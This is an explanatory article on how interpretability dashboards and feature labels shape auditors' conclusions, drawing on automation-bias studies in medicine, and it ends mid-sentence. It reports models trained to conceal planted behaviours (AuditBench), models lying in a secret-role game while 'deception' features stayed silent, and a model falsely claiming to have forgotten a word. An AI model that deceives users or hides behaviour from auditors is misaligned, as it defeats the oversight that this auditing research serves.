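# How interpretability tool interfaces shape what human auditors conclude about models

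## What does an auditor see in an interpretability tool, and what must the auditor infer?

Interpretability tools turn the internal workings of an AI model into something a person can read, usually short labels or paragraphs of text. Safety auditors, who are people or AI agents investigating a model for hidden or unintended behaviour, use these tools to look for problems that the model's answers do not reveal. The labels are guesses, usually written by another language model, and some are wrong, so an auditor's conclusions depend on both the audited model and how the tool presents the guesses.

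A developer audits a model to check for unintended behaviours, such as flattering users into bad decisions or secretly favouring one government. Asking the model about them is not enough. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 language models one of 14 such behaviours and then trained the models not to admit to it. An experiment like this, in which auditors search a model for a planted behaviour, is called an auditing game. The auditor can use black-box tools, which vary the prompt and collect the replies, or white-box tools, which read or change the numbers inside the model.

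The case for white-box tools has grown stronger. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why the interpretability team at the AI developer Anthropic has turned towards present-day safety work. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so the written reasoning may reveal less. Developers also have incidents to explain, including cyber exploits against real people and systems, and investigating them often depends on working out what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

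### From activations to features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes internally at one layer for one piece of text. People can't interpret this list directly, and examining the numbers one at a time helps little. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each concept.

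A feature is a direction in activation space that a tool treats as one unit of meaning. If superposition is the right account, it should be possible to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Bricken and colleagues write the sum like this:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $b$ is a fixed baseline, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature on this piece of text. The strengths are never negative, and they are sparse, meaning that almost all of them are zero. For a line from a crime novel, the sum might be the baseline plus 4.1 times a "deception" direction, 2.0 times a "card games" direction, and a few other terms.

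A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the network that learns the dictionary. Its encoder computes each $f_i(x)$ by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in $x$, adding a constant and replacing any negative result with zero. Its decoder then computes the sum above. Training reduces the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. It also reduces a penalty that grows with the total strength of the active features, which keeps the number of active features small. Nothing in this procedure uses the meaning of a feature, and features are named only after training.

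In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did this for Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The features and their labels therefore leave up to 35% of the variance unexplained. A concept can also be present in the model without having its own feature. Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary.

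Auditors have other units to choose from. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the natural-language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of language models that turns an activation into text and rebuilds the activation from that text. Its explanations can contain confabulations, which are false claims stated as if the tool had read them from the model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses single neurons, chosen partly by automated descriptions and top-activating passages, so an auditor using this method faces much the same problem of reading a label correctly.

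### What is on a feature dashboard

A feature dashboard is a screen that shows a feature's label, the texts that activate it and related statistics. *SAE Features*, a guide to the dashboards on the public interpretability platform Neuronpedia, describes a layout that follows Anthropic's. In an invented example, the dashboard shows feature 4127 from a chat model's dictionary, labeled "deception".

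The label is at the top left. It usually comes from automated labelling, in which one language model writes the label after seeing texts that activate the feature and another scores it. The label also affects which features an auditor opens. Neuronpedia lets users search more than 50 million features and other internal units by how closely their labels match a query. An auditor who searches for "lying" will find feature 4127 because of its label, whatever the model has been doing, and will miss a feature that does track lying but is labelled "formal correspondence".

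The auditor next sees the top-activating texts, which are short snippets where the feature activates most strongly, with the responsible tokens highlighted. For feature 4127, they might be a con man's patter in a novel, a report of a perjury trial, a forum post about an unfaithful husband and a column on bluffing at poker. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found that labels written from top examples alone are often concise and accurate for those examples but miss the rest of the feature's activation distribution.

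The activation histogram plots how often the feature fires at each strength, and the activation density beside it gives the share of tokens on which the feature fires at all. One page on Neuronpedia gives a density of 0.003%, or three tokens in every 100,000. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script and counted how many of the tokens that activated it were Arabic. The share was 25% where the feature was barely active and 98% above a strength of 5. A label can therefore be nearly perfect for strong activations and mostly wrong for weak ones. Arabic script is also an easy case to check, because a program can recognise it by its characters, whereas no such check exists for deception.

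Below or beside the histogram, the tool lists the output tokens that the feature promotes and those that it suppresses. It calculates both lists from the feature's direction and the model's output weights. For feature 4127, the promoted tokens might be "lied", "pretending" and "fake". On the real page with the density of 0.003%, the promoted tokens are nearly all forms of the word "dashboard", with weights of up to 2.17. The suppressed tokens include "wine", "bite" and "EconPapers" at around −0.3, which looks like noise. An auditor has to know that the two lists do not deserve equal attention. Bricken and colleagues point out that even a clean list can overstate a feature's role, because the weights may be too small to matter or the feature may fire only where other features have already made those tokens very unlikely.

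The steering control sets the feature to a chosen strength while the model generates text. Templeton and colleagues fixed a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest observed value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Setting a feature to zero, which researchers call ablation, removes its contribution. Many dashboards also let the auditor type in text and see how strongly the feature fires on it. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) built both kinds of check into *ConceptViz* because a correlation between a feature and a concept does not guarantee a causal link.

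### Three claims that one label can suggest

Suppose a company uses the chat model to answer its customers. A customer complains that the company lied about a refund. The model replies that the refund went out yesterday, which is false. The auditor opens the record and sees that feature 4127, "deception", fired strongly just before the reply. It is tempting to write down that the model was deceiving the customer and that the tool caught it. That sentence runs together three claims:

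- The topic claim: feature 4127 fires on texts about deception.
- The state claim: the model is representing deception now, as part of what it is doing in this conversation.
- The causal claim: feature 4127 makes the model deceive.

The dashboard mostly gives evidence about a feature's topic, and the top-activating texts alone are not enough to establish even that. Bricken and colleagues distinguish specificity from sensitivity. A feature is specific to deception if deception is usually present when the feature is on, which an auditor can check on texts drawn at random from every part of the activation histogram. It is sensitive to deception if it is usually on when deception is present. The Arabic feature they studied did not fire on some instances of the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature fired instead. Templeton and colleagues had trouble measuring sensitivity for abstract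 features. This is a problem for auditors who treat an inactive "deception" feature as a sign of honesty, because they are relying on its sensitivity.

To support the state claim, the auditor needs readings from the conversation itself and something to compare them with. The customer used the word "lied", so feature 4127 may have fired on the complaint rather than the reply. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things, and that a feature for harmful AI may fire while a model explains that its training made it harmless. The auditor would therefore run the conversation again without the accusation, and once more with the accusation but with a refund that really did go out. If the feature is part of a deceptive state, its strength should depend on whether the reply is false, not on whether the customer wrote "lied". Even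 then, the evidence is indirect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that nobody can observe a model's beliefs. To study whether a model privately suspected that it was being tested, they constructed inputs that a model would be more or less likely to take for a test, and checked that the readings changed accordingly.

To test the causal claim, the auditor needs a counterfactual test, changing an input or an internal value to see whether the behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. The auditor sets feature 4127 to zero and generates the reply many times. If the model still invents the refund, the feature was not necessary for the lie. Turning the feature up gives weaker evidence. When Templeton and colleagues raised a secrecy feature to five times its observed maximum, the model wrote out a plan to lie to the user, so the feature can push behaviour in that direction. But the feature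 does not ordinarily reach that level, and the researchers say that a similar experiment with a hate-speech feature does not show what the model would do in normal use. The auditor also needs a control, because a large enough change to almost any feature can spoil a reply.

Research on real features shows that one of these claims can hold without another. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes a model produce words related to reputation, although no simple description fits the texts that activate it. Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet to forget a word, and it falsely said that it had. They picked out a feature, active just before that answer, that represented inner conflict and dilemmas. Setting it to twice its maximum activation made the model reveal the word and explain that it could not forget. An auditor who searched the feature labels for "deception" would have missed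 this feature.

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of "deception" labels in *The Secret Agenda*. They put 38 models into a party game in which a player with a secret role does best by lying about it, and every model lied at least once. In the SAEs they examined, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" stayed inactive during most of the lies. They then steered more than 100 deception-related features in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and it went on lying. Turning down a banana feature by the same method did stop the model from mentioning bananas. The results are preliminary, with as few as two trials for some models. DeLeeuw and colleagues say the results don't settle whether the labels are wrong or lying arises from a computation spread over many features. The labels could also be accurate descriptions of what a text is about, since a player who falsely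 says "I am a Snail" has not produced a text about deception.

An unsupported explanation is a claim about a model that the auditor's available evidence does not establish. The top-activating texts support the claim "Feature 4127 fires on stories about con men." The auditor needs to make the comparisons to support "The model knew it was deceiving the customer," and somebody needs to intervene on the feature to support "this feature made it lie." Either of these last two claims might still be true, but a feature's label is not enough evidence to assert it.

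### Errors in using an automated aid

Psychologists studied automation bias in cockpits and hospitals long before anyone labelled features in a model. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, follows Mosier and colleagues in defining it as using an automated cue as a shortcut in place of a careful search for information. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* adds that people discount evidence that contradicts the aid, which is the part that matters most for audits.

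| Term | Meaning | In a clinic | In an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The tendency to accept an automated output and neglect information that contradicts it | A doctor reads the computer's summary of a heart tracing and barely looks at the tracing | An auditor reads "deception" and skips the texts underneath |
| Commission error | Acting on an aid's wrong output | A doctor prescribes a blood thinner for an irregular heartbeat that the computer reported by mistake | An auditor reports a lying model because a mislabelled feature fired |
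| Omission error | Missing a problem because the aid did not point to it | A prescriber overlooks a dangerous drug combination because no alert appeared | An auditor clears a model because no feature with a worrying label fired |
| Overreliance | Accepting an aid's output when it is wrong | A radiologist adopts a program's wrong reading of a mammogram | An auditor believes the label "deception" on a feature that fires on stage magic |
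| Underreliance | Rejecting an aid's output when it is right | A doctor overrides a correct allergy warning | An auditor dismisses a correct "deception" label as noise |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right | Of the diagnoses a doctor gives with 80% confidence, about 80% prove right | Of the findings an auditor reports with 80% confidence, about 80% prove right |

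Underreliance belongs in the table because a dashboard could eliminate overreliance by making auditors distrust every label, and they would then lose any benefit from the correct ones.

Medicine offers a useful comparison because researchers have measured how clinicians respond to incorrect automated summaries. They can give clinicians cases with known answers and an aid that is sometimes wrong, then count the mistakes. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which the software sometimes gave false alerts and sometimes missed necessary ones, with a control condition that had no alerts. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites studies in which radiologists misread mammograms at a program's suggestion and clinicians accepted mistaken computer readings of heart tracings. Outside auditing games, nobody can count an auditor's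 errors this way, because the right answers aren't known. But like the auditor of feature 4127, the clinician reading a heart tracing sees a short automated verdict on the same page as the evidence that could overturn it.

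## How often do clinicians follow a decision aid that is wrong?

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 suggestions wrong.

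*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that published the study, reports that experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was correct. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms, moderately experienced ones for 81.3% and very experienced ones for 82.3%. When the suggestion was wrong, the figures fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%. Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong, though there were only five in that group, with more than 15 years of practice on average.

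The 60-point drop among inexperienced radiologists combines the harm done by wrong advice with the benefit of right advice. According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had not compared these results with readings made without the aid, so the two effects can't be separated. If an inexperienced radiologist working alone would have been right 60% of the time, right advice raised accuracy by 20 points and wrong advice lowered it by 40. If the unaided figure was 40%, right advice raised accuracy by 40 points and wrong advice lowered it by 20.

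### Faulty advice in diagnosis

People trained to evaluate AI critically can still follow its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues) reports a randomised trial run in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians had the model's unmodified recommendations, and for the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

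Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the flawed set. These averages cover all six cases, including the three where both groups had sound advice. If the whole drop in reasoning scores came from the other three, it was about 28 points per case. As in the mammography experiment, nobody worked without the aid, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

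*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee et al., 2026) tested an aid laid out more like a feature dashboard. It underlines sentences in a child's medical notes that match the diagnostic criteria for autism and puts a suggested diagnosis above them. Twenty-one clinicians and trainees each reviewed four real cases, two with the aid and two without, and decided whether to refer the child for an autism evaluation. They were right in 62.5% of decisions when the aid's suggestion was correct and in 40.0% when it was wrong. Their confidence barely differed, at 1.31 and 1.40 on a scale from 0 to 2.

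The 40.0% figure rests on only 10 decisions about two children, so the two cases may have been hard. When the aid was wrong, trainees got all four of their decisions wrong, while fully trained clinicians got four out of six right. Without the aid, accuracy was 66.7%, slightly higher than with correct suggestions. In one of the two cases, the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence stating that the child had autism, while the aid suggested the opposite. Only two of the six people who saw that suggestion decided correctly, compared with three of the six who read the same notes without it. That is far too few people to prove anything, but it is a real instance of people siding with a summary that contradicted the text in front of them.

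People may also accept advice that they don't particularly trust. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and nine physicians each reviewed 21 short cases, 10 with correct AI recommendations and 11 with wrong ones. Participants rated their trust in the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than in the correct ones on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of the wrong ones (374 of 748). They accepted about 84% of the correct ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent but leaned strongly towards accepting.

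An auditing team that surveyed its members about their trust in a tool could therefore get a reassuring answer and still have a problem. The 50% figure calls for caution, though, because nurses don't ordinarily make all of these diagnoses on their own, the participants came from a paid online panel, and nobody verified their professional credentials. Some participants may have had no good way to check the recommendation.

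### What would have happened without the aid?

A clinician who agrees with a wrong suggestion may have made the same mistake independently, because a misleading case can mislead both the doctor and the software. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study, describes a way to distinguish this from following the suggestion. Physicians saw the AI's suggestions in some consultations, while in others the software produced suggestions that they never saw.

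Physicians made the same mistake as the AI in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%) when its wrong suggestion was on the screen, and in 19 of 47 (40.4%) when it was hidden. Most of the agreement that looks like automation bias therefore also occurred when physicians could not see the suggestion. The 16.5-point difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09), but the study was too small to rule out a large effect.

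Asking clinicians for their own answer first measures this more directly, because researchers can count the correct judgements that people abandon. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeat the task two weeks later with estimates from a working AI system. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level that a sample needs for direct DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 aided assessments (7%), an expert who had been right the first time gave a wrong answer when the AI was also wrong. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong the first time gave a correct answer when the AI was also correct.

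Rosbach and colleagues note that an earlier review of other medical specialties found rates of 6% to 11%. The denominator here is every consultation, including the many in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The rate would be higher if it counted only cases where the expert was right and the AI was wrong. On the other hand, people's estimates drift over two weeks, and without a second unaided round we can't tell how many of the 38 would have changed from right to wrong without the AI.

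The best evidence that clinicians can resist an aid's wrong advice comes from dermatology. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) showed 223 dermatologists 24 images of skin lesions. The dermatologists rated each lesion from definitely benign to definitely malignant, saw the AI's rating and could then revise their own. They knew the AI was about 80% accurate, but not which 5 of the 24 ratings were wrong.

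In 569 decisions, a dermatologist was right and the AI was wrong. The dermatologist kept the right answer in 487 of them and gave it up in 82, or 14%. Those 82 are 1.5% of all 5,352 decisions, well below the pathologists' 7%, which was also calculated as a share of all decisions.

The dermatologists also rarely followed the AI when it was right, so their resistance to wrong advice did not come from good judgement about when to listen. On 1,384 occasions the dermatologist was wrong and the AI was right, and the advice corrected only 139 of these errors, or 10%. When the two disagreed, dermatologists were, if anything, slightly less likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right than when it was wrong. That comparison is a little unfair to them, because images that a dermatologist misjudged are probably harder than ones that the AI was made to misjudge at random. Still, this underreliance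 would have made almost any aid look useless. Correct answers rose only from 3,422 to 3,476, a gain of one percentage point, and 1,245 mistakes remained despite correct advice.

Physicians reasoning about whole cases can fail to use good advice too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of the field, describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 92%.

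### Why an aid can help on average and still cause errors

The strongest evidence for AI support comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported breast screening. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one reader or two and helped the readers find suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, so AI support helped catch more cancers without raising the rate of false alarms. Reading workload fell by about 44%, according to Sánchez.

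The Swedish result is hard to dismiss because it comes from real patients and a working system, but it covers the whole screening process and doesn't show what radiologists did when the AI was wrong. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes an experiment that looked at this directly. When the AI missed the cancer, readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at those lesions less often and for less time. These omission errors are compatible with the Swedish result as long as the AI misses few cancers that radiologists would have found.

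A little arithmetic shows how this works. Let $e$ be the share of cases in which the aid is wrong, $r$ the clinicians' accuracy when it is right, and $w$ their accuracy when it is wrong. Their overall accuracy with the aid is

$$(1-e)\,r + e\,w$$

Suppose that clinicians are right 75% of the time alone, 85% of the time with correct advice and 35% of the time with wrong advice. If the aid is wrong in 5% of cases, their overall accuracy is 82.5%. In 1,000 cases, correct advice adds 95 correct diagnoses and wrong advice removes 20. The hospital sees an overall improvement, but 20 patients have a wrong diagnosis because of the aid. If the aid is wrong in 30% of cases, as it was in the main part of the mammography experiment, the same clinicians behaving in the same way are right only 70% of the time, which is worse than working alone. The aid lowers their overall accuracy if it is wrong in more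 than 20% of cases.

The invented numbers are deliberately lopsided because competent clinicians are usually right without help, so wrong advice can mislead more of them than correct advice can help. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a survey of 50 general practitioners assessing skin lesions, illustrates the imbalance. Correct output from a fictitious AI tool raised their accuracy from 73.6% to 86.8%, but only 10% correctly disagreed with the tool when it was wrong. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review of studies in this area, reaches the same conclusion as the arithmetic, that an aid can leave users worse off than no aid if it is wrong often enough and they trust it enough.

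Errors can also hide inside an average when clinicians partly accept a suggestion. The pathologists in the tumour-cell experiment gave roughly equal weight to their own estimate and the AI's. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had unlimited time, even though the AI accompanied more harmful reversals than helpful ones. Imagine two samples:

- The first has 60% tumour cells. The pathologist estimates 40%, the AI estimates 60%, and the pathologist settles on 50%. The error shrinks from 20 points to 10.
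- The second has 30%. The pathologist estimates 28%, the AI estimates 16%, and the pathologist settles on 22%. The error grows from 2 points to 8, and the sample drops below the 25% line.

The average error across the two samples has fallen from 11 points to 9. Of the changes, only the new mistake affects a decision about sequencing.

### Experience, time pressure and the difficulty of checking

Experience protects people to some degree, as it did in the mammography and autism studies. Rosbach and colleagues also found that pathologists with longer careers moved less towards the AI's estimate. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a later version of the review mentioned above, adds that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow incorrect advice.

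But experienced clinicians also rely less on correct advice. Küper and colleagues found that dermatologists with more experience were better at keeping their own correct answers and worse at accepting the AI's correct ones. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* cites one study in which the most junior readers gained the most from AI, and the mammography experiment, in which inexperienced radiologists were the easiest to mislead. Giving an aid only to senior staff would reduce the harm, but would probably also lose much of the benefit.

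Confidence is a less useful signal than it seems, because a person who feels sure after reading the AI's suggestion may be reporting that it reassured them. Pathologists who were confident in their unaided estimates shifted them slightly less towards the AI's, but those who were confident while using the AI shifted more. Confidence also rose overall when pathologists used the AI.

The pathology experiment put the experts under time pressure with a 10-second countdown for half of the images. They made 19 harmful reversals with the countdown and 19 without it. With the countdown, they gave the AI's estimate more weight, and their answers on the harmful reversals were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 without it. With so few reversals, this difference in error is only suggestive. Some earlier studies found that people rely on automation more when rushed, while others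 found that they rely on it less. A countdown also doesn't reproduce time pressure in a hospital well, because that pressure comes from the backlog of cases.

The difficulty of checking probably matters most for audits, since a label such as "deception" is much harder to verify than a count of tumour cells. In *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) conclude from earlier work that people defer more to an output when it is harder to confirm independently. The nurse-dominant study complicates this a little, because participants trusted the AI's recommendations less on cases they found difficult, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. In an exploratory analysis, the gap in trust between right and wrong recommendations also narrowed on those cases, so participants were less able to tell the two apart.

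### Do planted errors exaggerate the effect?

The main criticism of this research is that its aids are wrong far more often than anyone would tolerate in a clinic, and that many of them aren't real aids.

| Study | How often the aid was wrong | Source of the errors | Comparison without the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 mammograms, after 10 correct | Planted | None |
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 cases in one group | Planted | None |
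| Choudhury and colleagues | 11 of 21 cases | Planted | None |
| Küper and colleagues | 5 of 24 images | Planted | Same people, just before seeing the advice |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Substantial errors on about half of the images | Working AI | Same people, two weeks earlier |
| Leroy and colleagues | 2 of 8 cases | Working AI, with cases chosen to include errors | Other participants on the same cases |
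| *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot* | 51 of 140 consultations with visible advice | Working AI | Consultations with hidden advice |

Most of the dramatic results come from the studies at the top of the table, where researchers planted the errors and did not measure unaided performance. In studies that did measure it, the effect is smaller or less certain. Sánchez considers simulated reading experiments weak evidence, useful for suggesting hypotheses, and concludes that the research does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. Participants may also take less care when no patient depends on the answer, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge about their own experiment.

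A high error rate exaggerates the damage to average accuracy, as the arithmetic above shows. It may not exaggerate how readily people accept any particular wrong suggestion, and could even understate it. In the nurse-dominant study, participants learned after every case whether the AI had been right, and lost points for accepting bad advice. In one of the two sets of cases, their average trust rose to 5.4 out of 7 over four correct recommendations, dropped to 3.6 at the first wrong one and ended at 3.2. An aid that is wrong once in 200 cases gives its users far less reason to become suspicious, particularly if nobody tells them about the error. None of these experiments tested an aid that was wrong so rarely.

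## Why do experts keep a label that the evidence contradicts?

A clinician who sees a decision aid's suggestion only once may never discover that it was wrong. But most physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) still believed an AI's false labels after 60 chances to find out that they were false.

The physicians imagined that they were treating a fictional rare disease, Lyndsay syndrome, with a drug still under development. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and another 30 as "lowly sensitive". The patients appeared one at a time in random order, with no information except the label. For each one, the physician chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were worthless because, in both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

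The physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 to 100. The right answer is the difference between two recovery rates, which *When Success Is Not Enough*, a paper on how people judge treatments, calls $\Delta P$:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{drug}) - P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{no drug}) = 0.70 - 0.20 = 0.50$$

Both groups should therefore have received a rating of 50. The 105 physicians gave the drug to 89.3% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 55.7% of the "lowly sensitive" ones, and rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. On average, each physician left about 13 "lowly sensitive" patients untreated. Treating them would have produced six or seven more recoveries per physician.

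In a second experiment, with 118 other physicians, patients recovered 70% of the time whether or not they took the drug, so the correct effectiveness rating was 0 for both groups. The physicians still gave the drug to 78.3% of the patients falsely labeled "highly sensitive" and 36.8% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively.

### How uneven treatment makes the label look right

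Imagine a physician in the first experiment who keeps a rough count of how many patients in each group get better. The treatment rates alone produce these totals:

$$\text{"Highly sensitive": } 0.893 \times 70\% + 0.107 \times 20\% \approx 65\%$$

$$\text{"Lowly sensitive": } 0.557 \times 70\% + 0.443 \times 20\% \approx 48\%$$

The first group did better, as the AI had predicted, but only because the physician gave it more of an effective drug. This is selective testing, in which people who believe a label test it mainly where they expect it to hold, so the lopsided results look like confirmation.

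The error becomes visible when treated and untreated patients are compared inside each group. These are the expected numbers for an average physician:

| | "Highly sensitive" | "Lowly sensitive" |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 18.8 of 26.8 (70%) | 11.7 of 16.7 (70%) |
| Recovered without the drug | 0.6 of 3.2 (20%) | 2.7 of 13.3 (20%) |
| Recovered in total | 19.4 of 30 (65%) | 14.4 of 30 (48%) |

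The drug adds 50 percentage points in both columns. The physicians who trusted the label most had the least data for this comparison. The average physician saw only about three untreated "highly sensitive" patients, and anyone who treated all 30 saw none.

The physicians could reasonably keep some faith in the label because the samples were small. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, the recovery rates could easily differ by 10 or 15 points through luck, so even a careful physician couldn't have ruled out a small real difference between the groups. The ratings in the second experiment are harder to excuse, because physicians there saw an average of about 35 treated and 25 untreated patients, who recovered at the same rate.

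Recovery rates can't explain the second experiment, since 70% of each group recovered whatever the physician did. But the physician saw someone take the drug and get better about 16 times among the "highly sensitive" patients and about eight times among the others. A physician who counts these recoveries and forgets the 18 or so patients who recovered without the drug will conclude that the drug works and that the label is right.

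The ratings fit this explanation well. For "highly sensitive" patients, they were almost the same in the two experiments (69.5 and 67.6), although the drug's true effect was 50 in one and 0 in the other. The recovery rate among treated patients was 70% in both. Many physicians may have reported that rate, though Vinas and colleagues did not test this directly.

### Does uneven treatment explain the whole effect?

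In the second experiment, physicians who gave a group more of the drug tended to rate it as more effective for that group. The correlation was 0.57 for "lowly sensitive" patients and 0.23 for "highly sensitive" ones. The uneven treatment may not have caused the ratings, because a physician who believed the label from the start would have treated the "lowly sensitive" patients less and rated the drug lower for them anyway.

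An earlier pair of experiments gives better evidence. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025), in *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources*, gave the same task to 99 internet users and randomly assigned about half of them a tight drug budget. Even the tight budget was enough to treat every patient, but people who had it gave far fewer doses to the patients with the unfavourable label. They also rated the drug as less effective for those patients than people with the generous budget did. The statistical analysis traced this difference to the number of doses, so testing the drug less seems to have lowered people's opinion of it.

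People with the generous budget treated the two groups at about the same rate, and any small difference could have been chance. But they still rated the drug as more effective for the "highly sensitive" patients, which selective testing can't explain. They seem to have remembered the label from the instructions and let it influence their final judgement, whatever results they had seen. Selective testing was harder to rule out in the other 2025 experiment, where 170 psychology students tested a useless drug, because even those with plenty of money treated the groups differently.

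*Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions* describes a training workshop whose results support both parts of this account. Adolescents learned why they should ask what happens both with and without a supposed cause. Afterwards, they were less prone to false causal beliefs, partly because they tried the supposed cause less often and so saw more of what happened without it.

The pattern was much the same in 2025, when the labels did not come from an AI, so trust in AI may explain little of it. Among the physicians in the first 2026 experiment, neither attitudes towards AI nor the perceived reliability of this particular AI predicted how they treated the two groups. An auditor who is sceptical of AI in general could still test a label selectively.

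Vinas and colleagues also consider a more charitable explanation, that the doctors sensibly deferred to a classification system. Doctors learn to follow established protocols unless they have a strong reason not to. These doctors knew nothing about the invented disease, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated, so they may have assumed it had. The researchers reply that deference might justify the choice of whom to treat, but the effectiveness ratings should still have reflected the recoveries.

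The ratings of the useless drug are stronger evidence that deference alone doesn't explain the results. A physician who deferred completely to the AI should have expected little from the drug in "lowly sensitive" patients, and a physician who learned from the recoveries should have rated it at 0. The average rating of 47.2 is hard to explain either way, unless physicians credited the drug with recoveries that would have happened without it. Deference may still explain much of the gap between the two groups.

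The experiments show that a label can outweigh the evidence, but not how often this happens in hospitals. Vinas and colleagues recruited the physicians through Prolific, an online research panel, and relied on the participants' own statements that they were doctors. A clinician treating a patient would also know the patient's history, other illnesses and progress. That information could reveal that a label is false, but it could also give the clinician an excuse to keep it (for example, "she's sensitive to the drug, but her kidneys are weak").

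### Contrary evidence that people skip or fail to take in

The physicians had to assemble the contrary evidence from 60 separate screens. People also follow a wrong output when one or two readings would refute it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) studied this in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, with engineering students who supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid named the fault. The students could check its diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading stayed hidden until they clicked on it, so the researchers had a record of exactly which evidence each student had opened.

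The diagnostic aid was right for a long time and then named the wrong fault. In the first experiment, 18 students followed the wrong diagnosis. Seven had not completed the checks, which is the behaviour most people associate with automation bias. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong.

Students who caught the error spent much longer than usual on readings that did not fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it moved on at their normal speed. This suggests that the students who missed it kept checking the readings after they had stopped paying attention to the results, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking but not seeing."

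To test this explanation, the researchers ran a second experiment with 88 students. They stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had just seen. Eleven students had accepted it:

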